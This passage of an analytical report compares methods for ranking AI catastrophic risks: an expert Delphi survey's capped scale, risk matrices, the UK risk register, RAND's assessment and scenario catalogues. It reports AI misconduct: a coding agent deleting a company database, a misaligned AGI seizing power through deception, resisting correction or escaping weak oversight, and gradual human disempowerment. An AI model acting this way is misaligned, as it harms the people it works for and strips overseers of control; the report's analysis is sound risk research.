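Nothing can score above 5, so deaths beyond the first million do not raise the score, as in the capped example at the beginning of this report. An expert certain that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 would give the risk a mean of 5, and so would an expert certain that it would cause $100 billion of damage.

The financial threshold of $100 billion is low enough that much smaller events can reach it. Hurricane Katrina did about $170 billion of damage, according to the comparison Carlsmith used, so one AI-caused disaster on that scale would qualify. The financial threshold is also much lower than the threshold for deaths. If a life is valued at $5 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, while the same severity level requires 1 million.

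Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a $50 billion loss is too large for level 4 but too small for level 5.

These thresholds explain why the panel gave environmental harm from AI's energy use and hardware a higher chance of catastrophe than misalignment (12% compared with 9%, under pragmatic mitigations). Losses of $100 billion are enough to count as a catastrophe, so the estimates don't imply that data centres are a greater threat to human survival than misaligned AI.

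The scale also does not separately measure whether people can recover. A power failure across several countries counts as catastrophic even if engineers restore the supply within days, and permanent outcomes such as authoritarian lock-in get the same rating. The third premise of the argument for ranking AGI first, that nobody can correct the harm afterwards, therefore does not affect a risk's score once the harm is at level 5.

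### What happens with a sixth level

The next table adds a level for extinction to show how much the results depend on the top of the scale. All its percentages and weights are invented. Risk A resembles false information and has the same mean. Risk B resembles misalignment, with a 17% chance of catastrophe and an assumed mean of 3.40. One of B's 17 percentage points is for extinction, and A has none.

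| Outcome or score | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 3% | 6% |
| Minor | 12% | 14% |
| Substantial | 36% | 31% |
| Severe | 36% | 32% |
| Catastrophic, but humanity survives | 13% | 16% |
| Extinction | 0% | 1% |
| Mean if extinction scores 5, as now | 3.44 | 3.40 |
| Mean if extinction scores 6 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Mean if extinction scores 10 | 3.44 | 3.45 |

Adding a sixth level that scores 6 makes almost no difference. If *w* is the score for extinction, B's mean is 3.35 + 0.01*w*, so B overtakes A only when *w* is above 9. If each level stands for a harm a hundred times greater than the level below, continuing the scale puts the death of everyone about two levels above the death of a million people. Extinction then scores 7, and A still comes first.

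Weights proportional to the harm give a very different result. Suppose a substantial outcome means 50 deaths, a severe one 100,000, a survivable catastrophe 5 million and extinction 8 billion, with no deaths at the lower levels. A then has about 686,000 expected deaths and B has 80.8 million. Even if B had no chance of extinction and all 17 percentage points went to disasters that kill 5 million, its total would be 882,000, still higher than A's. Averaging the level numbers is therefore enough to keep B in second place in the original ranking, even without the ceiling.

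A 1% chance of extinction by 2030 is a high assumption. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by that year between 0.01% and 0.35%, under a stricter definition that requires about 800 million deaths. With exactly 800 million deaths, the lower estimate would add 80,000 expected deaths to B's 882,000, and the higher one would add 2.8 million. The extreme outcome would be a small part of the total under the lower estimate and most of it under the higher one, so even a better scale would have to be combined with an estimate of its probability.

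False information is more likely to damage elections, markets and trust than to kill 5 million people, so a ranking based only on deaths would largely leave out that damage. B's lead over A also depends on the assumption that A can't lead to extinction. Someone who thinks false information could set off a nuclear war would give A a few points for extinction as well.

### One catastrophe, several categories

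The study's misalignment category covers every AI system that acts against its designers' or users' goals, however weak the system is. One expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to complete its task, and said the same mistake with air passengers' records would cause mayhem. The score for misalignment combines failures like these with the possibility of a takeover, so the study's ranking of misalignment is not a ranking of misaligned AGI alone.

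Some of the danger from a misaligned AGI also falls under other categories. An AI that used deception and hacking to seize power would fit the definitions of both misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which explicitly includes harm by misaligned systems. The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe on the list, 21.5%. Part of that presumably reflects fear of a misaligned AI, but the category has only one figure, so nobody can separate that fear from fear of misuse.

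Competitive dynamics overlaps with both in another way, because a race between developers can cause other risks. One expert on the panel wrote that competition could push developers to cut corners on safety or to let AI systems improve themselves unwisely. If this led to a takeover by a misaligned AI, an expert could reasonably count the disaster under either competition or misalignment. Splitting one catastrophe across several entries can leave each of them ranked lower than a single entry would have been.

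The overlap also affects how to read the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If these were 18 independent risks at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

If the risks were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, the overall probability could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability from the result, because they didn't ask about it and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

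### Who rated which risk

Experts scored a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge of it. The number who did ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment and 71 for false information. A different group therefore scored each risk, and a gap of a few hundredths could simply mean that one group was more pessimistic than another. As Saeri and colleagues point out, people may also be especially worried about the risk they have chosen to study.

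The researchers list other reasons why the figures may be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than those who don't, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found. Of the experts whose responses could be tracked, 20% took part. The panel was 79% European or North American, and only nine members worked for a leading AI company. But a panel asked today might well be more worried, because this one answered before the security incidents of summer 2026, including an OpenAI model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which Axios mentions in its report on the study.

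To avoid the problem of different groups, Saeri and colleagues showed all 272 experts the full list in one question and asked which three risks concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts misalignment at 18%, but it misnames the most common choice, so this figure may also be unreliable. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. On that evidence, misalignment worries the panel more than the average risk does, but less than weapons and cyberattacks or power centralization.

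This question has no ceiling, so experts could give extinction any weight they liked. Their answers are therefore evidence against the idea that a better scale alone would have put misalignment first. But the question covers only five years, and an expert who expects AGI in 2035 could leave misalignment out and still fear it most in the longer term.

### Should anyone rank risks this way?

Ordinal scores cause the same difficulties in risk matrices, the coloured grids that many organisations use to combine a likelihood score with a severity score. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the standard criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the likely risks are mild and the severe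 ones are unlikely.

AI risks roughly follow that pattern, as the three invented risks from the beginning of this report illustrate. Suppose a matrix multiplies the study's severity level by a likelihood score, which is 5 for probabilities above 80% and 1 for probabilities below 5%.

| Risk (invented figures) | Likelihood × severity | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | 5 × 4 | 20 | 900 |
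| Engineered pandemic | 1 × 5 | 5 | 1 million |
| AGI catastrophe | 1 × 5 | 5 | 40 million |

Fraud ranks first in the matrix by a wide margin, and the matrix doesn't distinguish between the other two. Ranking the three by expected deaths would almost reverse this order.

The Delphi study let experts divide 100 points among five levels of severity, so they could express both a likely small harm and an unlikely large one. A risk matrix would have made them choose one square. Reducing their answers to a mean loses some of this additional information. Reading the chance of catastrophe alongside the mean recovers part of it, but the top level still doesn't distinguish a million deaths from extinction.

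There is still a reasonable case for using such methods, because companies have to decide where to assign safety staff before anyone has worked out how to weigh deaths against the loss of democracy. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, looking for ones that could handle unlikely, high-impact events. They "strongly recommended" both the Delphi method and risk matrices, the latter because they let people compare and prioritize risks. Delphi surveys combine many points of view and let people answer anonymously from anywhere.

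Saeri and colleagues defend their scale on similar grounds, since one survey had to cover very different kinds of harm. Anyone calculating expected harm has to make the same comparisons and express them as numbers. This makes the assumptions easier to see, but no less debatable.

Koessler and Schuett also say that none of the techniques they reviewed is sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies should use several together. For a ranking like this one, a company could use the mean scores to sort ordinary harms, and separately estimate the deaths and the chance of recovery for each risk that might kill more than a million people.

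## How governments score the risk: the UK register and RAND's global assessment

Governments also have to compare very different dangers on one scale, because the same officials plan for floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics. The UK government does this in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The register's latest edition, published in July 2026, has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

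The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk. They describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate the chance of that scenario within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. They also assess its impact in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences determine the score. Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the results.

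| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | significant |
| 5 | above 25% | catastrophic |

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is much less likely.

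AI does not appear as a separate risk on this grid. The grid covers acute risks, which are sudden events that require an emergency response, and the government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change. AI affects the scores only through other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

### What the grid would do to an AGI catastrophe

The next table shows how an AGI catastrophe would score if officials assessed it anyway. It again spreads the forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up study evenly over the years to 2100.

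| Forecast by 2100 | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Experts on AI, 3% | 0.2% | 1 or 2 |
| Concerned group, 20% | 1.4% | 3 |

If AGI probably won't arrive until the late 2030s, the chance within five years is lower than this, and even the concerned group's forecast could score 1. The lowest band has no floor, so a chance of 0.19% gets the same score as one in a billion. Officials update the register regularly, so the score would rise as AGI came closer, but perhaps not until there was little time left to prepare.

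The impact score has a ceiling, like the scale in the Delphi study, so human extinction could not score higher than the loss of drinking water. The government raised the score for that loss to the maximum of 5 in 2026, after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than expected.

Excluding "highly unlikely extremes" might matter even more. In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, Noy and Uher (2022) survey solar storms, supervolcanoes, pandemics and misaligned AI, and warn that ordinary economic methods fail for disasters this large. They quote the economist Martin Weitzman on the race between "how rapidly probabilities are declining and how rapidly damages are increasing". An example with invented figures shows what happens when damages grow faster than probabilities shrink.

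| Deaths | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 80,000 |

Each outcome is five times less likely than the one above it but ten times worse. A planner who ignored every outcome with a chance below 0.1% would leave out 120,000 of the 150,000 expected deaths. If the probabilities fell twentyfold at each step instead, the smallest disaster would contribute the most expected deaths, and the planner would leave out far fewer. Nobody knows which pattern AI follows, but the argument for ranking AGI first depends on a pattern like the fivefold one.

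The register can include a risk that has no precedent. It lists a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although no such mistake has ever led to a nuclear exchange. But officials may model an unfamiliar danger on a familiar one. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) admits that, before Covid-19, its worst-case scenario for a pandemic was based on influenza. Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. Treating AI mainly as an aid to cyberattacks might be a similar mistake.

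A misaligned AGI also doesn't fit either of the government's two ways of estimating likelihood. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials assess a malicious risk by combining the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Accidents and natural hazards have no attacker, so officials assess them differently. A misaligned AGI would begin as an accident, since nobody meant to build it, but might then resist its operators deliberately, as an attacker would. Officials would have to decide how to classify it, and so whether to use a two-year or a five-year horizon, before estimating its likelihood.

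A good defence of the register is that it exists to help people prepare for emergencies. Many disasters cut off power or fill hospitals, so the government prepares for these consequences whatever the cause. Stockpiles and backup generators would help after a serious AI accident but not after human extinction. The register's omission of AGI is therefore poor evidence that the government thinks the danger is small. The omission is also a reason not to use the register as a ranking of the worst things that could happen.

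### The Chronic Risks Analysis

Since July 2025, the UK government has assessed long-term risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks and gives none a numerical score, because officials considered probabilities less useful for problems that last for decades and affect one another. Instead, they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how each risk might worsen others.

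The AI entry covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The main risks it lists are biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. It also mentions that criminals or states might use AI to design bioweapons, and that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The longer-term uncertainties it lists are unemployment and an arms race between countries. The entry does not mention loss of control.

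The analysis encourages organisations to think 20 years ahead and beyond, so its time horizon can't explain this omission. The definition of a chronic risk may partly explain it. Chronic risks gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. That fits passive loss of control reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for Bostrom's treacherous turn, which would follow years of apparently good behaviour. Such an event would be acute when it happened, but it is too distant and uncertain for a method that looks five years ahead.

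### Criticism from Parliament

MPs have complained about the treatment of AI since the register first included it. In 2023 the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. The government also removed chronic risks from the grid in that year's edition, as Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes.

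Jones was in government by the 2026 edition and helped present it. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that he spoke about criminals using AI for cyberattacks. The seven new risks include attacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data infrastructure, all carried out by people with AI as, at most, a tool.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them in his written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. His answer gives no likelihood or impact for these scenarios, so readers can't compare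 them with a pandemic or a power cut.

The government has since discussed the subject more openly. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the institute believes, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". This warning is much stronger than the one in the Chronic Risks Analysis, but it still doesn't include a probability. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, three years after Jones had asked for something similar.

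### RAND's comparison of six hazards

The United States has an assessment that is closer to a ranking of the worst possible disasters. Congress required it in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, and researchers at RAND, a research organisation, wrote it for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers events that could significantly set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. It compares AI with nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

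This starting point avoids two problems with the UK grid. Only global disasters qualify, so extinction isn't grouped with a national water failure, and the researchers begin with the extremes that UK officials exclude. A RAND research brief lists mortality, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability as the consequences that contribute to risk, so a disaster that most people survive but civilisation can't recover from would also count as severe.

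RAND's main finding on likelihood, according to its newsletter, is that global catastrophic risk as a whole has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade. Supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets don't explain the increase, because human activity doesn't make them more frequent.

A trend is easier to defend than a probability. AI systems are becoming more capable and more people use them, so someone can be confident that a danger is increasing without knowing whether it has risen from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 5% to 10%. But a trend alone can't show which danger is greatest, because a small risk that doubles may still be far smaller than a large one that stays the same.

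Natural hazards are easier to score because they leave records. Noy and Uher report an estimate, based partly on astronomy, that a solar flare strong enough to threaten human extinction might occur once in 20 million years. But experts can disagree even when there are records. Researchers usually describe a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 as a once-in-a-century event, which implies a chance of almost 10% per decade, but another estimate puts that chance between 0.46% and 1.88%. If experts can differ by a factor of five to twenty about a kind of storm that has already happened, much larger disagreements about AGI are not surprising.

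AI also differs from the other five hazards because it can contribute to some of them. Willis and colleagues discuss its possible role in nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of economies, governments and infrastructure. They separately discuss "global human disempowerment", the outcome closest to a takeover by a misaligned AGI. A nuclear war that an AI system helped to start could count as a risk from nuclear weapons or from AI. Counting it under both would exaggerate the total risk, but counting it only under nuclear weapons would understate the risk from AI.

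Disempowerment matters most to a claim about misaligned AGI in particular, and it has the least evidence behind it. The nuclear and pandemic routes involve weapons and diseases that people already understand fairly well. These routes support the view that AI as a whole is among the gravest dangers, but they don't show that an AGI acting on its own goals is worse than a person misusing AI.

### Three degrees of loss of control

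The severity of losing control may be easier to grade without considering likelihood. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, devised the scheme described at the beginning of this report, which grades such events as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

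A deviation causes too little economic damage to count as a national-level event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment. Bounded loss of control causes enough damage to pass that threshold. Strict loss of control means an outcome such as human extinction.

Both axes run from 0 to 100, and Stix and colleagues call them arbitrary. They had no natural unit for persistence, so they used economic impact as a proxy for both qualities. They say the boundaries are meant to guide intuition. As with the levels in the Delphi study, nobody can multiply a scenario's position by a probability to get expected harm.

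The proxy is also weak because a harm's cost may not reflect how long it lasts. A worldwide computer failure might cost billions of dollars and be over in days, while an AI that had quietly copied itself beyond recovery might cost almost nothing at first. The AI would matter far more to anyone worried about irreversible harm. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so the scheme doesn't grade a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

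The scheme is more useful for choosing a response. Bounded loss of control is harmful on a national scale but possible to contain, so a sudden case would suit a register like the UK's. Officials could write a reasonable worst case for it and plan for the emergency. Strict loss of control leaves nothing to plan for afterwards, so all the effort has to go into prevention.

Stix and colleagues recommend starting with conditions that people can already control. A developer or government should ask whether an AI system will work somewhere dangerous, such as a power grid or the military, what resources it can reach there, and what it has permission to do. People can restrict these without knowing the system's goals. The restrictions also help against simple malfunctions, which could cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment.

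They give no probability for any of the 12 scenarios, but they argue that competition will push people to give AI systems more access and authority, and that society will very probably face a threat of losing control eventually. The argument is theoretical, and it is hard to compare with a five-year forecast because it gives no date.

The probability of loss of control depends heavily on how it is defined. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. Its definition includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which happens all the time. The probability is close to 100% on that definition, but it might be 1% or far less for strict loss of control. An official who combined the first probability with the severity of the second would get a risk score that is far too high.

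### Scoring threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses another common formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat means whoever might cause harm, and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting damage. The federation, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, wrote the report with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

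This overlaps with the UK method, since British officials already combine intent, capability and vulnerability when they estimate the likelihood of an attack. Keeping the factors separate makes it easier to see what a policy would change. For instance, restricting access to dangerous models reduces the threat, better oversight reduces vulnerability, and stronger public health plans reduce the consequences.

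The formula works best when the threat exists independently of the weaknesses it exploits, as a burglar exists whether or not a door is locked. The federation points out that threat and weakness may be harder to separate for very powerful AI, because weak oversight could turn the AI system itself into a threat. An AI might also be more likely to attempt a takeover when it can see that the attempt would succeed.

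Invented figures can illustrate how this can distort the result. Suppose oversight is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, an AI has a 10% chance of trying to escape control and an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, so the chance of escape is 1%. If it is weak, both chances are 90% and the chance of escape is 81%. The true average is 41%. An analyst who averages each factor before multiplying gets 50% for threat and 50% for vulnerability, and so a result of only 25%.

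An analyst can avoid this error by estimating the vulnerability first and then the threat given that vulnerability. The third factor, consequence, is also a problem if a misaligned AGI could block every attempt at recovery. For most dangers, a government that fails to prevent an attack can still limit the damage, which is why the federation recommends investing in resilience. Against such an AGI, resilience would do little to reduce the consequence, and governments would have to rely on reducing the threat and the vulnerability. The federation therefore asks policymakers whether decisive evidence is likely to arrive before a harm becomes permanent, and whether they can collect it sooner.

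## Other AI outcomes that may be as severe and as permanent

Even if every AI system does what its owner wants, people could still use those systems to fight wars, make pathogens or rule over everyone else. An AGI that escapes control is the most severe AI risk only if it is worse than these outcomes too. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) describes 13 such disasters for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering. It scores each one out of ten for plausibility (how likely the scenario is) and severity (how likely it is to become an existential catastrophe if it happens).

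| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | unreliable AI spreads through medicine, finance and government | 7 | 2 |
| Unchallengeable Monopoly | one AI company grows too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | automation leaves most people without work or influence | 6 | 4 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | terrorists use AI to make pathogens and other weapons | 5 | 8 |
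| Catalytic Conflict | a false alarm starts a nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
| The 60 Second War | the US and China use weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| Cascading Collapse | a computer virus disables an automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Silent Strings | a coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology worldwide | 3 | 5 |
| Heaven on Earth | people become addicted to virtual worlds | 3 | 4 |
| Freedom in Security | emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
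| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | an AI company seizes power to stop its rivals | 3 | 4 |
| Hell on Earth | ideologies that glorify suffering take over | 2 | 8 |
| 2084 | China uses a lead in AI to conquer the world | 2 | 6 |

Martin says the scores come from intuition rather than rigorous analysis and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more study. The scenarios grew out of a 2019 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimates put about 40% of the probability on war, misuse and "other" combined. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7.

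The plausibility scores also assume a future 10 to 20 years away in which AI has advanced gradually and mostly does what people ask. AGI takeover has no score, so the list can't show directly whether takeover is worse than any of these scenarios.

Martin considers war the biggest threat on the list and thinks 21st Century Visigoths may be comparable. Multiplying the two scores gives a similar result, with 40 for Visigoths, 36 for the 60 Second War and 35 for Catalytic Conflict. The scores are best read as a rough ranking, because a severity of 8 can't mean an 80% chance of existential catastrophe when Martin writes that Visigoths would probably not cause one by itself.

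### A permanent dictatorship

In Authoritarian Pivotal Act, a company secretly builds a superintelligence that obeys it. The company fears that less careful rivals are close behind and wants to prevent an AI disaster, so it buys into key industries, places advisers in governments and uses drones to disable the armed forces of countries that resist. It becomes a world government that nobody can remove.

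*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity for its own ends is also powerful enough to do so for whoever controls it. (The paper defines AGI as a system much better than people at virtually all intellectual work, a higher bar than the one used here.) Anyone who accepts that a misaligned AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage should therefore accept that someone who controls an AI could gain one too.

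A human ruler with equal power might do less harm, however, because the ruler would probably want humanity to survive and a misaligned AGI might not. Martin gives this scenario a severity of only 4 partly for that reason. But a cruel ruler could be much worse.

Martin also doubts that anyone would get that far. A company would have to solve alignment largely on its own, hire talented people for an antisocial plan and keep the plan secret. A state seeking conquest would need a military lead of more than a century of progress, enough to be confident of winning a nuclear war. The Delphi panel was more worried. It put the chance of catastrophe from power centralization at about the same level as from misalignment, though its definition of catastrophe included far smaller disasters.

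Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost the support of the army. AI could weaken all three limits through life-extending medicine, the conquest of every rival, and automated police and soldiers. Martin still expects some dissent to survive. Human rulers or their heirs can also change their minds, while an AGI with a fixed goal has reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. A dictatorship therefore looks somewhat easier to reverse than an AGI takeover, but reversing it might still take a very long time.

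### An engineered pandemic

In 21st Century Visigoths, a poorly funded terrorist cell uses a stolen AI model and ordinary laboratory equipment to design a virus. The cell leaves contaminated food in several large cities, and within months the virus kills more than half of the world's population.

An AI-assisted biological attack doesn't require AGI, so it could come sooner than a takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans for such an attack, compared with internet access alone. Those models are long out of date, and they also cite 2025 tests by Anthropic and OpenAI that found newer models more useful. An attacker still needs laboratory skills and equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. Martin adds that few people want to kill everyone, so an attack that kills a great many people is much more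 likely than an attempt at extinction.

These outcomes differ from takeover mainly in whether humanity could recover afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic, but not existential, if it affects roughly 10% of humanity and allows eventual recovery. One of its examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. The paper also cites research estimating that a collapse with no recovery is extremely unlikely.

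How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors depends on whether future generations count. Suppose a pandemic kills 4 billion people and an AI takeover kills all 8 billion. If only people alive today count, the pandemic has the same expected harm as the takeover when it is twice as likely. If the long-term future outweighs everything else, and survivors have a 99.9% chance of rebuilding (an invented figure), the pandemic has to be about a thousand times as likely for the expected harms to be equal.

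Recovery could be harder than after the Black Death because the knowledge of how to make the weapon would survive. Martin describes a world in which anyone who rebuilds remains vulnerable to attack by the next small group with the same tools. Preventing such attacks would require close surveillance of everyone, which Freedom in Security describes as how democracies turn into dictatorships. Reducing the risk of a pandemic can therefore increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

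### Losing power gradually

Humanity might also lose control without a coup or an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, vote and take part. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

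"Let Them Eat Cake" describes how this could happen. AI tools first make workers more productive, then learn enough from the workers to replace them. A basic income keeps people fed, but most tax revenue now comes from a small elite that can lobby against taxes or move abroad. Strikes have no effect because nobody needs the workers, and automated police leave protesters with little power. Eventually some of the elite question whether people who contribute nothing should have a say in government.

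Martin considers this quite plausible but rates its severity at 4, since a government with no ideology to impose might not oppress people much. Kulveit and colleagues consider it more serious, because a permanent loss of influence over society is an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, even if everyone is comfortable.

The two routes also differ in how they become irreversible. A misaligned AGI would resist correction. In gradual disempowerment, people could reverse any of the early steps but may never see a good enough reason to. Each step makes them more dependent on AI and less able to go back.

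Safety tests are more likely to catch a sudden loss of control than a gradual one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the two as separate catastrophes. The leading AI companies typically test their models for capabilities related to the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testing one model can show whether it is able to hack a computer, but not whether a country has become too dependent on AI to change course.

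### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a more general distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, large event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. The philosopher Toby Ord takes the decisive view, writing that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

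Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040, in which society collapses even though no single AI system is powerful enough to cause it. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. People no longer trust the news or their governments. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war.

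A hypothetical example shows how several moderate harms, rather than one rare event, can make permanent collapse much more likely. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of a major shock, and a healthy society fails to recover from one such shock in 1,000. The chance of permanent collapse over 50 years is then about 0.25%. If false information, unemployment and insecure software raise the failure rate to one in 20, the chance rises to about 12%. The shocks are no more frequent, but collapse is about 47 times as likely because of harms that would each score as moderate in a ranking of separate risks.

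The table at the start of this report lists fraud and AGI catastrophe in separate rows, with separate expected harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harm from fraud belongs in the catastrophe row, because fraud makes a catastrophe more likely. A ranking that treats each risk as independent leaves this out. A ranking also can't treat the probability of catastrophe as a fixed property of AGI, since that probability depends on how well people deal with ordinary harms.

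One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how a Covid-19 outbreak in one region disrupted the whole world. Interconnection could make a collapse global, but not necessarily permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Martin's Cascading Collapse begins with a similar cyberattack and might kill millions, but Martin thinks extinction is very unlikely because people would restore manual systems and adapt.

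Critics also say the idea is too complicated to make predictions with. Kasirzadeh agrees that it is complex, but sees this as a reason to look for warning signs and simulate how the harms interact. Until somebody does this, there is no good way to tell a society approaching a threshold from one with ordinary problems, and almost any harm can look like a step towards collapse. The accumulative view gives good reason to doubt rankings that treat risks separately, but it doesn't yet provide a better ranking.

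Kasirzadeh recommends dealing with decisive risks through central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

### Futures with vast suffering

Some people consider an outcome with enough suffering worse than extinction. Grey and Segerie describe suffering risks, or s-risks, as futures that contain far more suffering than all of history. For instance, trillions of artificial minds might be forced to work, or scientists might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain.

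How severe these outcomes are depends on a value judgement. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, so extinction loses 100. A future full of suffering might be worth −900, a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss would then equal that of extinction even if it were only a tenth as likely. Someone who thinks suffering can never make the future worse than nothing would reject the negative value and rank these outcomes as no worse than extinction.

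In Hell on Earth, AI propaganda spreads an ideology that glorifies suffering until most people accept it. Martin points out that fascism and violent jihadism each won over millions of people without forced conversion. He still considers the scenario unlikely because it requires extremely persuasive AI and a group determined to use it this way. The severity score is 8 instead of 10 because the ideology might not last. Like the Delphi scale, this scale has a maximum, so an outcome worse than extinction cannot score higher than extinction.

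S-risks raise the same difficulty as Pascal's mugging, because the possible suffering can be so large that it dominates a decision even when its probability is tiny. Nobody knows whether artificial minds can suffer at all. S-risks also overlap with takeover, since a misaligned AGI might itself create minds that suffer, which Bostrom calls "mind crime".

### Does obedience swap one danger for another?

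Takeover requires an AGI that doesn't do what people want, while most forms of deliberate misuse require one that does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment tends to lower the risk of takeover and raise the risk of misuse.

Let *a* be the chance that an AGI is aligned, *t* the chance that a misaligned one takes over, and *c* the chance that someone uses an aligned one to cause an equally severe catastrophe. The total risk is

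(1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *c*.

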